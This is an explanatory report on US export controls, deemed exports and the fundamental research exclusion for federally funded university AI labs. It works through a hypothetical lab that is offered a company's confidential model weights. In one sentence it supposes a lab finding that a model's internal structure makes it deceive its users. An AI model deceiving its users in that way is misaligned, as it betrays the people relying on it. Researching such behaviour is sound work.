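# Research security rules, deemed exports and the fundamental research exclusion for university AI grantees

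## What the rules cover and whom they bind

US universities that do artificial intelligence (AI) research with federal money must follow two sets of rules. Grant conditions govern what researchers must disclose, what training they must take and which foreign ties they may keep. Export controls govern who may receive certain goods, software and technical knowledge, and they can apply even when nothing leaves the country. A lab that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States has made a "deemed export" to that colleague's country. Most university research is exempt from export controls under the fundamental research exclusion, which covers work whose results the researchers intend to publish, but the grant conditions still apply to that work.

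The exclusion rests on a policy from 1985, when the main output of a university lab was the scientific paper. An AI lab also produces software and trained models, and it may get access to a company's unreleased systems. How the two sets of rules treat software, models and such access largely determines how much work on the most capable AI systems universities could do while staying open.

### Federal money and open labs

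Federal agencies paid for 55 percent of university research in fiscal year 2024, or $64.7 billion of $117.7 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The federal share was higher in computer and information sciences, at about $2.6 billion of $4.0 billion. The Defense Department supplied about $1.2 billion of that federal money, while companies gave the field $188 million. A typical computer science department that refused federal terms would have to replace about two thirds of its research budget.

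(The Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War. President Trump made that a secondary title by executive order, as announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025), and the House voted in July 2026 to put the name into law, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026).)

A professor, the principal investigator, designs the project, and a university official submits the grant proposal. The National Science Foundation (NSF) calls this official the Authorized Organizational Representative and, according to Mondaq's *New NSF Policy On Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, expects the official to make certifications and commit the institution to the project. Professors vouch for their own disclosures, but the university also vouches for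 its professors. The grant money goes to the university, which hires the students, buys the computers and is accountable to the agency.

The Uniform Guidance, 2 CFR Part 200, sets the common terms for federal awards, and its future is unsettled as of early December 2026. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rewrite on May 29. The rewrite would carry out an earlier order giving political appointees the final say on grants, including the power to end them (Taylor and Zhang, 2026, *FYI science policy news*). A spending law signed in September bars OMB from finalizing it through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). NSF had planned to align its grantmaking with the proposal, but in November van Deelen reported that the agency would not do so for now (2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With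 OMB, for Now*).

Labs funded this way routinely publish their results. Other scientists can build on a result or find mistakes in it only if they can read it. Much of the exchange is informal, through drafts, seminars and conversations at meetings. University research is also training, so students do much of the work, and in computing many of them come from abroad. In *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) credit much of the US lead in the field to foreign students who came for a degree and stayed. They concede that "hard data is difficult to obtain" on how many such students tighter scrutiny now turns away.

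### The Cold War dispute and NSDD-189

By the early 1980s senior US officials saw this openness as a leak. The argument went back to the Bucy report, a 1976 Defense Science Board study. In 1982 Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared Soviet intelligence to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner" drawing in Western patents and know-how. Officials had begun telling university microelectronics researchers on defense contracts that export rules covered the release of their results, and had abruptly refused permission for particular foreign visits. Days before an optics symposium in San Diego, the Defense Department warned speakers that their unclassified talks might break export rules or their contracts, and speakers withdrew more than 150 of 626 papers. Most of those papers came from government employees or defense-funded projects, so the department could have reviewed them long before.

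The Defense Department and NSF had meanwhile sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel on the question, led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, much of it military, but that very little of it had come from universities and open science. In a warning that bears on AI labs, the panel said its concern on campus was the "know-how" a visitor picks up through long participation in a project, and it expected the risk to grow as university research moved closer to applications.

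The National Academies report also gave reasons why the alarm had risen when it did, including a shrinking gap between research and weapons and the growth of dual-use technology, which has both military and civilian uses. Because companies were paying for much of the dual-use work, the government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some fields, and classification and contract terms no longer covered everyone who had it.

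Corson's panel sorted university research into three groups. By far the largest should stay completely open, and a few areas clearly called for classification. Between them lay a small "gray area" where limited restrictions made sense, and a technology had to meet four tests to fall into it:

- it was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to application;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
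- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States was the only source, or shared it only with friendly countries whose controls were as tight.

For gray-area work, the panel would have let the government bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly in government-supported projects. The government would also have had 60 days to review manuscripts, but authors would have kept the right to publish. The panel opposed any use of export controls on such work. It generally preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy because it reasoned that controls would slow American research and a determined adversary would find other channels.

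The Reagan White House issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. The directive applies to fundamental research, a term for scientific and engineering work, whether basic or applied, that researchers normally publish and share widely with their colleagues. It distinguishes this work from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Where national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the means of control is classification. Before making an award, each agency must decide whether to classify the research, and it must review its awards periodically afterwards.

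The directive treats research as either secret or open. Corson's panel had proposed a middle course for research that was sensitive but not sensitive enough to classify, with bars on some participants and a review period for manuscripts. The White House's simpler rule let a lab know on the day of the award which kind of project it had, but the government gave up the panel's milder controls. Much of the current argument over AI research is about whether to bring such controls back.

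Scientists had fought for the policy, and Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* described it as a milestone. The White House (1985) said it responded to fears that efforts to stop leaks of sensitive technology would stifle open scientific exchange. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive's last sentence forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes," which leaves room for restrictions under export control law and the research security provisions that Congress has passed since 2018. A later president can also withdraw NSDD-189, because it is a presidential instruction to agencies.

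No president has done so. Lawyers writing on Mondaq in March 2026 said the directive was still current but that its premise, that open university research is an advantage and not a weakness, was under pressure. Aiken and colleagues want Congress and the president to reaffirm the directive. They also oppose any new category of "sensitive but not classified" research, which would revive a gray area.

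### Grant conditions and export controls

Grant conditions come from many sources. *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), an inventory kept by the Association of American Universities, draws on six annual defense acts, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a 2021 presidential memorandum (NSPM-33), and separate policies at the main research agencies. Export controls come from fewer sources. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with civil and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items and technical data.

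| | Grant conditions | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defense acts, CHIPS and Science Act, NSPM-33, agency policies | Export Control Reform Act and EAR; Arms Export Control Act and ITAR |
| Whom they bind | Institutions that take federal research money, and the researchers on the awards | Everyone, whoever pays for the work |
| Who enforces them | The funding agency; the Justice Department, through the False Claims Act | BIS and the State Department; the Justice Department for crimes |
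| Main penalties | Refused, paused or lost funding; civil settlements | Prison, fines, loss of export privileges |

A lab can satisfy export controls and still fail research security rules, or the reverse. When the Defense Department introduced security reviews for fundamental research in 2023, Mondaq's *New U.S. Department Of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews For Universities* warned that even lawful contacts with listed organizations or foreign talent programs could cost an applicant future funding. A project funded entirely with private money has no federal grant conditions, but export controls still apply to any deemed exports in that lab.

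Export violations carry the heaviest maximum penalties. BIS's *Penalties* lists up to 20 years in prison and $1 million in fines per criminal violation, and a civil maximum of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under the U.S. Code, the criminal penalties apply only to people who act willfully, but any violation can bring a civil penalty. For military items, the civil maximum is about $1.2 million per violation, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

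For grants, the government's main legal tool is the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its loss from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A proposal that omits a professor's foreign funding can be the basis of such a claim. Jenny (2026), the Justice Department official in charge of these cases, described the act to a House subcommittee in June as a flexible way to fight grant fraud, in *Statement for the Record*. Sidley's *In House Hearing, DAAG Jenny Discusses FCA Enforcement Priorities Related to Grants* lists undisclosed foreign funding first among three priorities from the hearing. The legal risk can extend well beyond one project because, as National Law Review's *Federal Certification and Contracting Requirements for Colleges and Universities* notes, some of the certifications that agencies now require cover the whole institution.

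The settlements have been small. Stanford paid $1.9 million over undisclosed foreign support for 12 faculty members, according to the Department of Justice's *Stanford University Agrees to Pay $1.9 Million to Resolve Allegations*. Ohio State agreed to pay $2.1 million in a case over ties to China, GRC Report's *Ohio State Agrees to $2.1 Million Settlement Over Undisclosed China Ties* reported in August 2026. Each university spends more than $1.5 billion a year on research, so each settlement is a little over 0.1% of its annual research spending.

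Losing grants would hurt a university far more than a fine. Andrew Read, Penn State's head of research, told faculty in July that one researcher's mistake could lead to paused funding, lost funding and a bar on future funding for the whole university, according to WPSU's *Penn State head of research alerts faculty to increased federal scrutiny* (2026). That threat can change what universities do even without a fine. In October the Defense Department announced that audits at 30 universities had led to more than 80 actions to end foreign relationships. Some of the partners were not on the department's list of problem institutions, according to the release carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*.

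### What an AI lab holds

An outsider who wanted to profit from an AI lab's work could target its ideas and papers, training code, model weights, computing time, or access to a company's model.

The 1985 policy was written with ideas and papers in mind. Published results are open to everyone, and the exclusion covers results intended for publication. People also carry with them the kind of unpublished know-how that troubled Corson's panel, such as which settings keep a training run stable and which promising experiments failed.

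Labs often release training code alongside the paper. Unreleased code counts as software under the rules, and showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague is a deemed export, just as explaining controlled technology is. Whether the code is controlled depends on where it came from and how it is classified on the Commerce Department's list.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of certain very capable models on the control list as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, and BIS formally removed the entry effective November 19, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

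Computing time is an odder case, because someone who rents time on a cluster of advanced chips receives only results. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology. The November rule departs from that advice by requiring a licence to send advanced chips to data centers that supply large amounts of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier lobbied for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the power to act without one. The rule focuses on data centers and the companies they serve, so a doctoral student's account on a campus cluster raises different questions.

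The lab may have access to a company's model through an ordinary paid account, a special arrangement that exposes the model's inner workings, or a copy of the weights. The company sets the terms of that access, usually by contract. If those terms require secrecy, they are hard to reconcile with a policy based on publication.

### The example lab

A hypothetical lab can illustrate the rules. It has grants from NSF and the Defense Department to develop a new method for training language models and test it on a mid-sized model. The principal investigator is American and writes papers with a researcher at a Chinese institute on a federal restricted-entity list, which names foreign organizations the government considers security risks. The staff are a Chinese doctoral student, an Indian postdoc and a permanent resident born in Iran. A company has offered the lab the weights of an unreleased model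 if everyone who works with them signs a confidentiality agreement.

The two sets of rules affect different people in this group. Export controls treat the student and the postdoc as foreign persons, but not the permanent resident, whatever passport that person holds. Grant conditions focus more on affiliations and sources of money, so the American has the most to explain. In July 2026 NSF announced that it intends to bar senior researchers from working with listed organizations on research it funds. The ban would cover the co-authored papers if they come out of the NSF project.

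The company's offer involves both. The lab's own method, tested on its own model and written up for a journal, looks like the research that NSDD-189 was meant to leave unrestricted. But once the lab signs for the company's weights, part of the project depends on material it has promised not to share.

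## Deciding whether a project is fundamental research

A university decides for itself whether a project counts as fundamental research. Its export control office compares the project's agreements with section 734.8 of the EAR (15 CFR 734.8) and records the reasoning, and the university is responsible for any mistake. It can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or a classification, but under the same regulations neither counts as a ruling on whether the item is subject to the EAR. The office also has to repeat the review when terms change, because a project can lose the exclusion partway through, usually when someone signs a new agreement.

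### The Commerce Department's test

Under section 734.8, technology or software falls outside the EAR if it "arises during, or results from, fundamental research" and the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted the present wording in a rule that took effect that September. Holland & Knight (2016) advised clients that the definitions had changed in ways that mattered to universities, but that the scope and substance of the regulations had not changed much.

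No rule issued in 2026 appears to have changed the section. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, current to August 17, 2026, lists no amendment to the section after June 2016. The bureau's November chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), amends part 734, but the changes described by Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) concern chips, data centers, foreign-made products and the old control on model weights.

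Falling outside the EAR is better than having a licence because the lab does not have to classify the item and can share it with a colleague of any nationality without asking Commerce. But the exclusion covers only items. The EAR also restrict certain activities of Americans, such as some kinds of help with missiles or with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and those restrictions apply even if the lab plans to publish. Treasury sanctions are a separate set of rules.

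The test has four parts, and a project has to pass all of them.

**Technology or software.** The exclusion applies only to technology and software, not to physical goods. Under the EAR, technology means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Training code is software. Some academic work, such as a theorem about why a training method converges, may fall outside the definition of technology, in which case the EAR do not cover it.

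The exclusion covers material **arising during or resulting from the research**. In an AI lab, "during" extends it to the half-finished code, training logs and whiteboard conversations that come long before a paper. If the exclusion covered only finished results, a lab working on controlled technology might need a licence for its Chinese student to attend the weekly meeting.

The EAR define fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The work can be basic or applied. NSDD-189 contrasted fundamental research with industrial development and production, but the EAR definition omits that contrast and relies on the absence of restrictions. The definition also doesn't mention universities, so a company's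 research can qualify if the company publishes it freely.

Under the EAR, research is **intended for publication** to the extent that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. Such research qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

A neighboring provision, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers work that is already public. Technology or software is "published" once it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough, as is unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested public.

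The same provision covers manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that researchers submit in the hope of publication, including those they send to foreign co-authors and reviewers. The example lab's principal investigator can therefore email a draft to the Chinese co-author without an export licence. NSF's planned ban on working with listed organizations would be a separate obstacle to sending it.

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine make firearm parts. Only the first is likely to affect an AI lab. A lab that builds its own cryptography into a tool for private computation should check that component separately, even if it posts everything online.

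### Reviews and restrictions

Section 734.8 allows a sponsor to review a paper before publication, within limits, without affecting the project's status as fundamental research. The sponsor can review it solely to protect patent rights, provided that the review delays publication only temporarily. The section sets no maximum number of days, so the university has to judge when a delay stops being temporary. A sponsor may also check the manuscript for confidential information that it gave to the researchers. Federal agencies and federally funded research centers may use their own systems to review their scientists' work.

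The word "solely" qualifies both of the allowances that university labs use. Suppose a contract gives a company 60 days to look for patentable inventions and also lets it remove "commercially sensitive findings." The patent review alone would be allowed. But the second clause lets the company remove the lab's own findings as well as information the company supplied, so the researchers are no longer free to publish, and the exclusion no longer applies to whatever that clause covers.

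A project loses the exclusion if its sponsor has the right to approve publication, even if the sponsor has never refused approval. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory, tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if neither sponsors nor the government must approve publication and the staff have accepted no citizenship-based limits on the research team.

The citizenship point is less obvious, because a team of Americans can publish as freely as anyone. The regulation lists limits on foreign participation among its examples of "specific national security controls" on government-funded research, but it has no matching example for private sponsors. However, a company that asks for an all-American team will nearly always have a national security or proprietary reason, and the general definition rules out restrictions accepted for either reason, so Berkeley Lab's blanket reading is the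 safe one.

Federal money can come with other controls that have the same effect:

- the agency reviews manuscripts and may withhold permission to publish;
- the researchers may not show unpublished results to people who are not US citizens;
- foreign nationals may not work on the project.

An award's reminder to obey export control law is not such a control, and neither is a general reminder that the government may classify the work. Both reminders are common, and an administrator who treats them as restrictions will give up the exclusion unnecessarily.

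Informal promises are harder to catch. The definition depends on whether the researchers have accepted restrictions, even without a signed contract or the university's consent. The parallel State Department rule, which Oklahoma State University quotes in its guidance, covers restrictions accepted by "the University or its researchers." A professor who emails a program manager promising to hold a result until the agency is comfortable with it has arguably accepted a restriction, though the contract in the university's files would show no restriction. The export control office can address this only by asking professors directly and telling them early not to make such promises on their own.

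A project's results qualify for the exclusion again once every restriction has expired or the sponsor has lifted it. Government-funded results also qualify again once the researchers have satisfied all the national security controls and are free to publish. Until then, the results stay under the EAR, and the lab has to check whether it needs a licence before a foreign colleague sees them.

The older rule was looser on this point. Under section 734.11, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a lab kept the exclusion for any export consistent with the controls in its contract and lost it only for exports that broke them. For example, a lab whose contract let it share unpublished results with a British partner could do so under the exclusion. Under the current wording, the exclusion applies only once the researchers are free to publish, so the same lab would have to check whether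 that sharing needed a licence.

### Defense contracts

The example lab has a Defense Department grant, and grants for basic research usually don't restrict publication. Contracts, however, follow procurement rules, and many defense contracts include the Disclosure of Information clause, number 252.204-7000 in the department's supplement to those rules. The government has been rewriting its procurement rules since 2025, so the wording in the signed award matters more than the clause number.

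The usual form of the clause forbids the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the contract to outsiders unless the information is already public or the contracting officer, the official who manages the award, approves in writing. A university that accepts those terms gives the government a veto over publication and therefore loses the exclusion.

The clause's third exception is a written determination by the contracting officer that the project is fundamental research. The university and the agency must first agree on the scope of the work, and the project must involve no "covered defense information," a category that includes controlled technical information with military uses. A university that wants the determination should request it with the proposal, while it can still change the statement of work. If the project needs some sensitive data, the university can propose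 splitting the project in two, so that restrictions on the sensitive task do not also apply to the publishable research. A university that is a subcontractor has to make the request through the main contractor, because only the government's contracting officer can make the determination.

A May 2010 memorandum by Ashton Carter, then the Defense Department's head of acquisition, gives universities a good argument that their projects are fundamental research. It treated all research funded from the basic research budget as fundamental, wherever it took place. It also treated applied research on a university campus as fundamental, except in rare cases where the work was likely to reveal the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods critical to defense. Work on a general method for training language models would easily qualify under these terms, but a project to tune a model for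 a particular weapon's sensors may not. The memorandum does not cover contracts funded from a later-stage development budget.

The contracting officer may still refuse or never answer. The university can then decline the contract or run it as restricted work. Signing first and sorting out publication later, as professors sometimes propose, is a poor plan because the restriction binds the project from the start and a determination may never come.

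### The narrower test for military technology

The State Department has its own version of the exclusion for technology on the US Munitions List, the catalog of military items that the ITAR control. The Commerce Department's rules do not cover items on that list, so a lab has to know which department controls its technology to know which test to apply. Most language model research does not involve the Munitions List, though some defense projects do.

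The ITAR treat fundamental research as one way information can enter the "public domain." The definition is now in section 120.34, though some university guidance, including Stony Brook University's, still cites the old number, 120.11. The text posted by CustomsMobile limits this to research "at accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." The Commerce Department's wording doesn't mention a type of institution or a country.

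Suppose an independent nonprofit institute in Ohio trains vision models, has accepted no restrictions and will publish everything. If its model helps civilian drones avoid power lines, and the technology falls under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, the unpublished results are outside the EAR from the first day. If the institute instead develops technology for a missile seeker that the Munitions List covers, its unpublished results remain controlled technical data because the institute is not an accredited university. A university professor who did the seeker work during a sabbatical in Germany would not qualify for the exclusion either, because the research took place outside the United States.

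Even a US university can rely less on the exclusion under the ITAR. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for research administrators, warns that unpublished results may not be in the public domain unless the responsible federal agency has approved their release. In 2014 guidance, AUECO, the association of university export control officers, described a more permissive reading. Because the definition of public domain includes fundamental research, people commonly take it to exclude research results from the ITAR altogether. The wording supports either view, because resulting information that "is ordinarily published" could refer to a kind of research or to the status of particular results.

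A lab with a Munitions List project should not rely on the more permissive reading when a student's legal position is at stake. The ITAR definition also lacks the EAR's list of reviews that do not affect the exclusion and its provision for restoring the exclusion after a restriction expires.

### Inputs, equipment and goods

Researchers' most common mistake is to assume that a fundamental research project makes everything in the lab exempt. The exclusion covers what the research produces, but a note to section 734.8 explicitly leaves out controlled technology or software that someone gives the lab for use in the research. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, guidance from the national accelerator laboratory at Stanford, applies the same limit to material under either the EAR or the ITAR.

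For an AI lab, such inputs might include a chip maker's confidential documentation, a defense agency's dataset or a company's unreleased weights. They keep whatever status they had when they arrived, even if the lab plans to publish every result it gets from them. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* tells researchers that they must protect controlled information they receive for a project even if their results are fundamental.

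Using published inputs does not complicate a project's status as fundamental research. An open-weight model that anyone can download and redistribute is already outside the EAR, and so is a public dataset. The source of a component therefore matters more than how powerful it is. Building on a small confidential model can complicate the project's status even when building on a larger open model would not.

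Export controls still apply to goods that a project uses or produces. The exclusion does not cover a server with advanced chips that a lab ships to a partner abroad, or a robot that the lab builds in an openly published project and sends to a demonstration in Singapore. The lab can still send the paper describing the robot to any country.

Most things Americans own are subject to the EAR, and being subject to it does not mean that an item is forbidden or even needs a licence. Anything subject to the EAR that is not on the Commerce Department's control list falls into a residual category called EAR99, and most exports of EAR99 items need no licence. A lab that finds a controlled input therefore classifies it first, then determines whether a licence is needed.

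### Papers, code, weights and know-how

An AI project produces several kinds of output, and the researchers may plan to publish some and keep others private. The exclusion applies to each output separately.

A **paper** is the easy case. Section 734.8 covers the technology in it while the authors are writing it, and section 734.7 applies once they post or submit it. This changes only if the paper contains controlled information from an outside source.

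**Training code** qualifies if the researchers are free to release it and have not decided to keep it private. Under another note to section 734.8, research results become subject to the EAR once someone decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. If a professor decides midway through a project to reserve the code for a start-up, for example, the code becomes subject to the EAR, though the paper can remain outside it. Code that the lab simply hasn't cleaned up and posted is in a better position, because nobody has restricted it and the researchers are still free to publish it.

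**Weights the lab will release** should qualify on the same reasoning. Neither section mentions weights, and lawyers disagree about whether they are technology or software. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. BIS took a similar view in January 2025, when it put certain weights on the control list under a code whose letter E denotes technology. One can also argue that weights resemble object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people cannot read. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. The dispute makes little difference for weights the lab will release openly, because both sections cover technology and software.

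How a lab releases its weights is a bigger uncertainty. Many labs restrict access. They may ask users to apply, limit downloads to approved researchers, or attach a licence that forbids redistribution. Section 734.7 requires availability to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination," and a download page with an approval step does not obviously meet that standard. A short form that anyone can complete is probably not a problem, but a licence that forbids redistribution is hard to reconcile with the text. If a lab wants the protection of section 734.7, the simplest course is to post the weights under terms that let others share them.

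Past practice favors labs that release their models fully. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post critical of the policy, the 2025 control on weights did not cover models whose weights were public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they are published, so a licence requirement for the original lab would come too late. A future government could still try to restrict release beforehand, and it is unsettled whether the Constitution would allow this. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

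**Model weights that a lab withholds** lose the exclusion and become subject to the EAR as soon as the lab decides not to release them. The lab's motive does not matter, whether it is safety or profit. The consequences are mild for now, because BIS has removed the list entry for model weights and an ordinary university model will usually be EAR99.

That could change without a new entry on the list. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could have two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* describes how export control authority applies to such models in practice as unsettled. A mid-sized academic model is an unlikely target for such a letter, but the department can still control privately held weights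 even though the list entry was removed.

Training runs also produce intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, most of which labs delete. The EAR do not directly address checkpoints. Because the EAR treat research as intended for publication when the researchers are free to publish it, the better reading is that a checkpoint stays outside the regulations while the lab is free to release it and has not decided to withhold it. A lab can easily strengthen its case by stating in its data plan that checkpoints are available on request.

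**Unpublished know-how** is covered by section 734.8 if it counts as technology and arose during research that the team is free to publish. The exclusion therefore leaves the kind of knowledge that worried Corson's panel almost entirely uncontrolled, and section 734.8 offers little help to policymakers who want to keep frontier training skills in the country. The lab has to treat know-how from a company's confidential system as an input to the research, not as something that arose during it.

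### The example lab before and after it signs

Before the lab signs the company's agreement, it has accepted no restrictions, assuming its Defense Department grant has no publication controls, and it intends to publish. At that stage, its own method, code and model fall outside the EAR if it plans to release them.

How signing the agreement affects the exclusion depends mostly on how it defines confidential information and how much control it gives the company over papers. If the agreement protects only the weights and documents that the company supplies, and the company may check drafts only for those, the lab's own results keep the exclusion. Section 734.8 allows this kind of check by "a sponsor of research," but a company that lends weights and pays for nothing may not count as one. The university would do well to have the agreement describe the company as a sponsor.

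The lab's position is much worse if the company must approve publication or if "confidential information" includes whatever the lab learns from the model. Suppose the lab finds that a particular internal structure makes the model deceive its users. The lab considers this a scientific result, but the company may consider it a disclosure about its architecture. If the company can stop the paper, the finding is subject to the EAR until the company allows publication. Research on the inner workings of leading models runs into this problem constantly because its results describe technology that another organization keeps secret.

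A broad agreement may also restrict the NSF project that the lab started on its own, if it covers all work by the people who sign it or all research "relating to" the company's model. The university should limit the agreement to a named project with its own staff list and storage, and exclude the federally funded method. A model that the lab makes by further training the company's weights should be treated as restricted in any case, because publishing it would also publish what the lab promised to protect.

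The table gives the lab's position under each kind of agreement. "Outside" means outside the EAR. "Subject" means the lab must classify the item and check for a licence requirement before a foreign member of the group receives it.

| Item | Before signing | After signing, if the company checks papers only for what it supplied | After signing, if the company must approve publication |
|---|---|---|---|
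| Paper on the lab's own method | Outside | Outside | Subject until approved, if the agreement covers it |
| Training code the lab will release | Outside | Outside, once free of company material | Subject until approved, if the agreement covers it |
| The lab's own weights, for open release | Outside, on the better reading | Outside, on the better reading | Subject until approved, if the agreement covers them |
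| The lab's own weights, kept private | Subject | Subject | Subject |
| Know-how from the lab's own experiments | Outside | Outside | Subject until approved, if the agreement covers it |
| Findings about the company's model | None yet | Outside, except details the company supplied | Subject until approved |
| The company's weights | Not in the lab | Subject | Subject |
| Company model with further training by the lab | None yet | Subject | Subject |
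| Servers and other equipment | Subject | Subject | Subject |

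## Checking what foreign members of the lab may see

A lab that holds something subject to the EAR, such as a company's confidential chip documents, has to work out which of its members may see it. Scott (2023) explained the test in *Management Alert*, written for the Commerce Department's inspector general. A university needs a licence to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one.

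Most university projects never get that far, because the fundamental research exclusion covers what they produce. Hiring a foreign researcher does not create a deemed export either, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells its staff. For anything the exclusion does not cover, the export control office works through these steps:

1. Find the item's ECCN, which is its code on the Commerce Control List.
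2. Ask whether the person's access would release technology or source code.
3. Establish whether the person is a foreign person and, if so, which country counts.
4. Look up whether the item needs a licence for that country.
5. Look for a licence exception.
6. Apply for a licence, or restrict the person's access.

### Finding the ECCN

An ECCN has five characters. The first digit gives the broad category, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item: A for finished goods, B for production and test equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. For example, 3A090 covers certain advanced AI chips, and 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing those chips and many other electronic items.

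A deemed export involves technology or source code, so the office needs the classification code for the information, which often differs from the one for the machine. A server with listed chips may come with an unlisted manual, because for most entries the list covers only the information "required" to reach the controlled level of performance. Instructions for mounting the server in a rack, for example, do not help anyone design its chips. The list and the notes on reading its technology entries are in two supplements to part 774, according to the eCFR.

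The simplest way to classify a company's material is to ask the company, because professors rarely know enough about a vendor's product to classify it themselves. The university's agreement can require the supplier to give the ECCN before it sends anything.

### What counts as a release

Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either with a foreign person in speech or writing. In a lab, this could happen through a shared file, a code review, a training session or a conversation at a whiteboard.

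The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counted "visual inspection by foreign nationals of U.S.-origin equipment and facilities" as a release. Read literally, that could include a lab tour. An inspection now counts only if it reveals something controlled, and a visitor who looks at a closed server learns nothing about how to make its chips.

For the same reason, operating a machine usually releases no controlled technology. A student who runs training jobs on a cluster of advanced chips sees error messages and results, but not the chip's design. The EAR also define "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS reads this as requiring all six, so operating instructions alone do not count as "use" technology.

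However, some list entries name operation or maintenance separately, so the office has to read the entry itself. Stony Brook University also warns that repairing equipment, or receiving technical instruction about it, may release controlled technology. A student who helps a vendor's engineer fix a machine may see much more than one who only runs it.

A student whose account can open a folder of controlled files has not received a release until the contents are revealed, but a lab without access logs will have trouble showing that nobody looked at them. Giving someone a password or decryption key can also require a licence if the lab knows that doing so will lead to an unauthorized release. Storing controlled files separately is much easier to defend than keeping them on a shared drive and trusting people not to open them.

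The deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a foreign student may run a compiled program even if the student would need a licence to read its source code. Lawyers dispute whether model weights count as object code. If they do, giving a foreign colleague a copy inside the United States is not a deemed export, but sending the same file abroad is still an export.

### Which country counts

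A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. People on student or work visas are foreign persons, even if they have lived in the country for years or have a green card application pending.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a release under the EAR as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If someone is a citizen of one foreign country and a permanent resident of another, the bureau goes by the status obtained last. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore treated as Canadian.

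The ITAR test is broader. The text posted by CustomsMobile treats a release of military technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country where that person has ever held citizenship or holds permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions* compares the two tests. Under the ITAR, the same engineer would count as both Canadian and Chinese, and a licence application would be subject to the State Department's policy of generally denying exports to countries under a US arms embargo, which Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* describes.

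The Commerce Department's test assigns each person one country, which an administrator can find quickly, but it ignores ties that may outlast a change of passport. The State Department's test considers those ties, presumably because a leak of weapons data would do more damage, but it also flags people who left a country as children. A university should ask about past citizenships only when a project involves military technical data, because the answers make no difference under the EAR.

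### Licence requirements and exceptions

Each list entry gives the reasons for control, such as national security or regional stability. The office checks these reasons against the person's country on a chart in the regulations. For some items, including advanced chips, the office must also read special rules in the text of the regulations.

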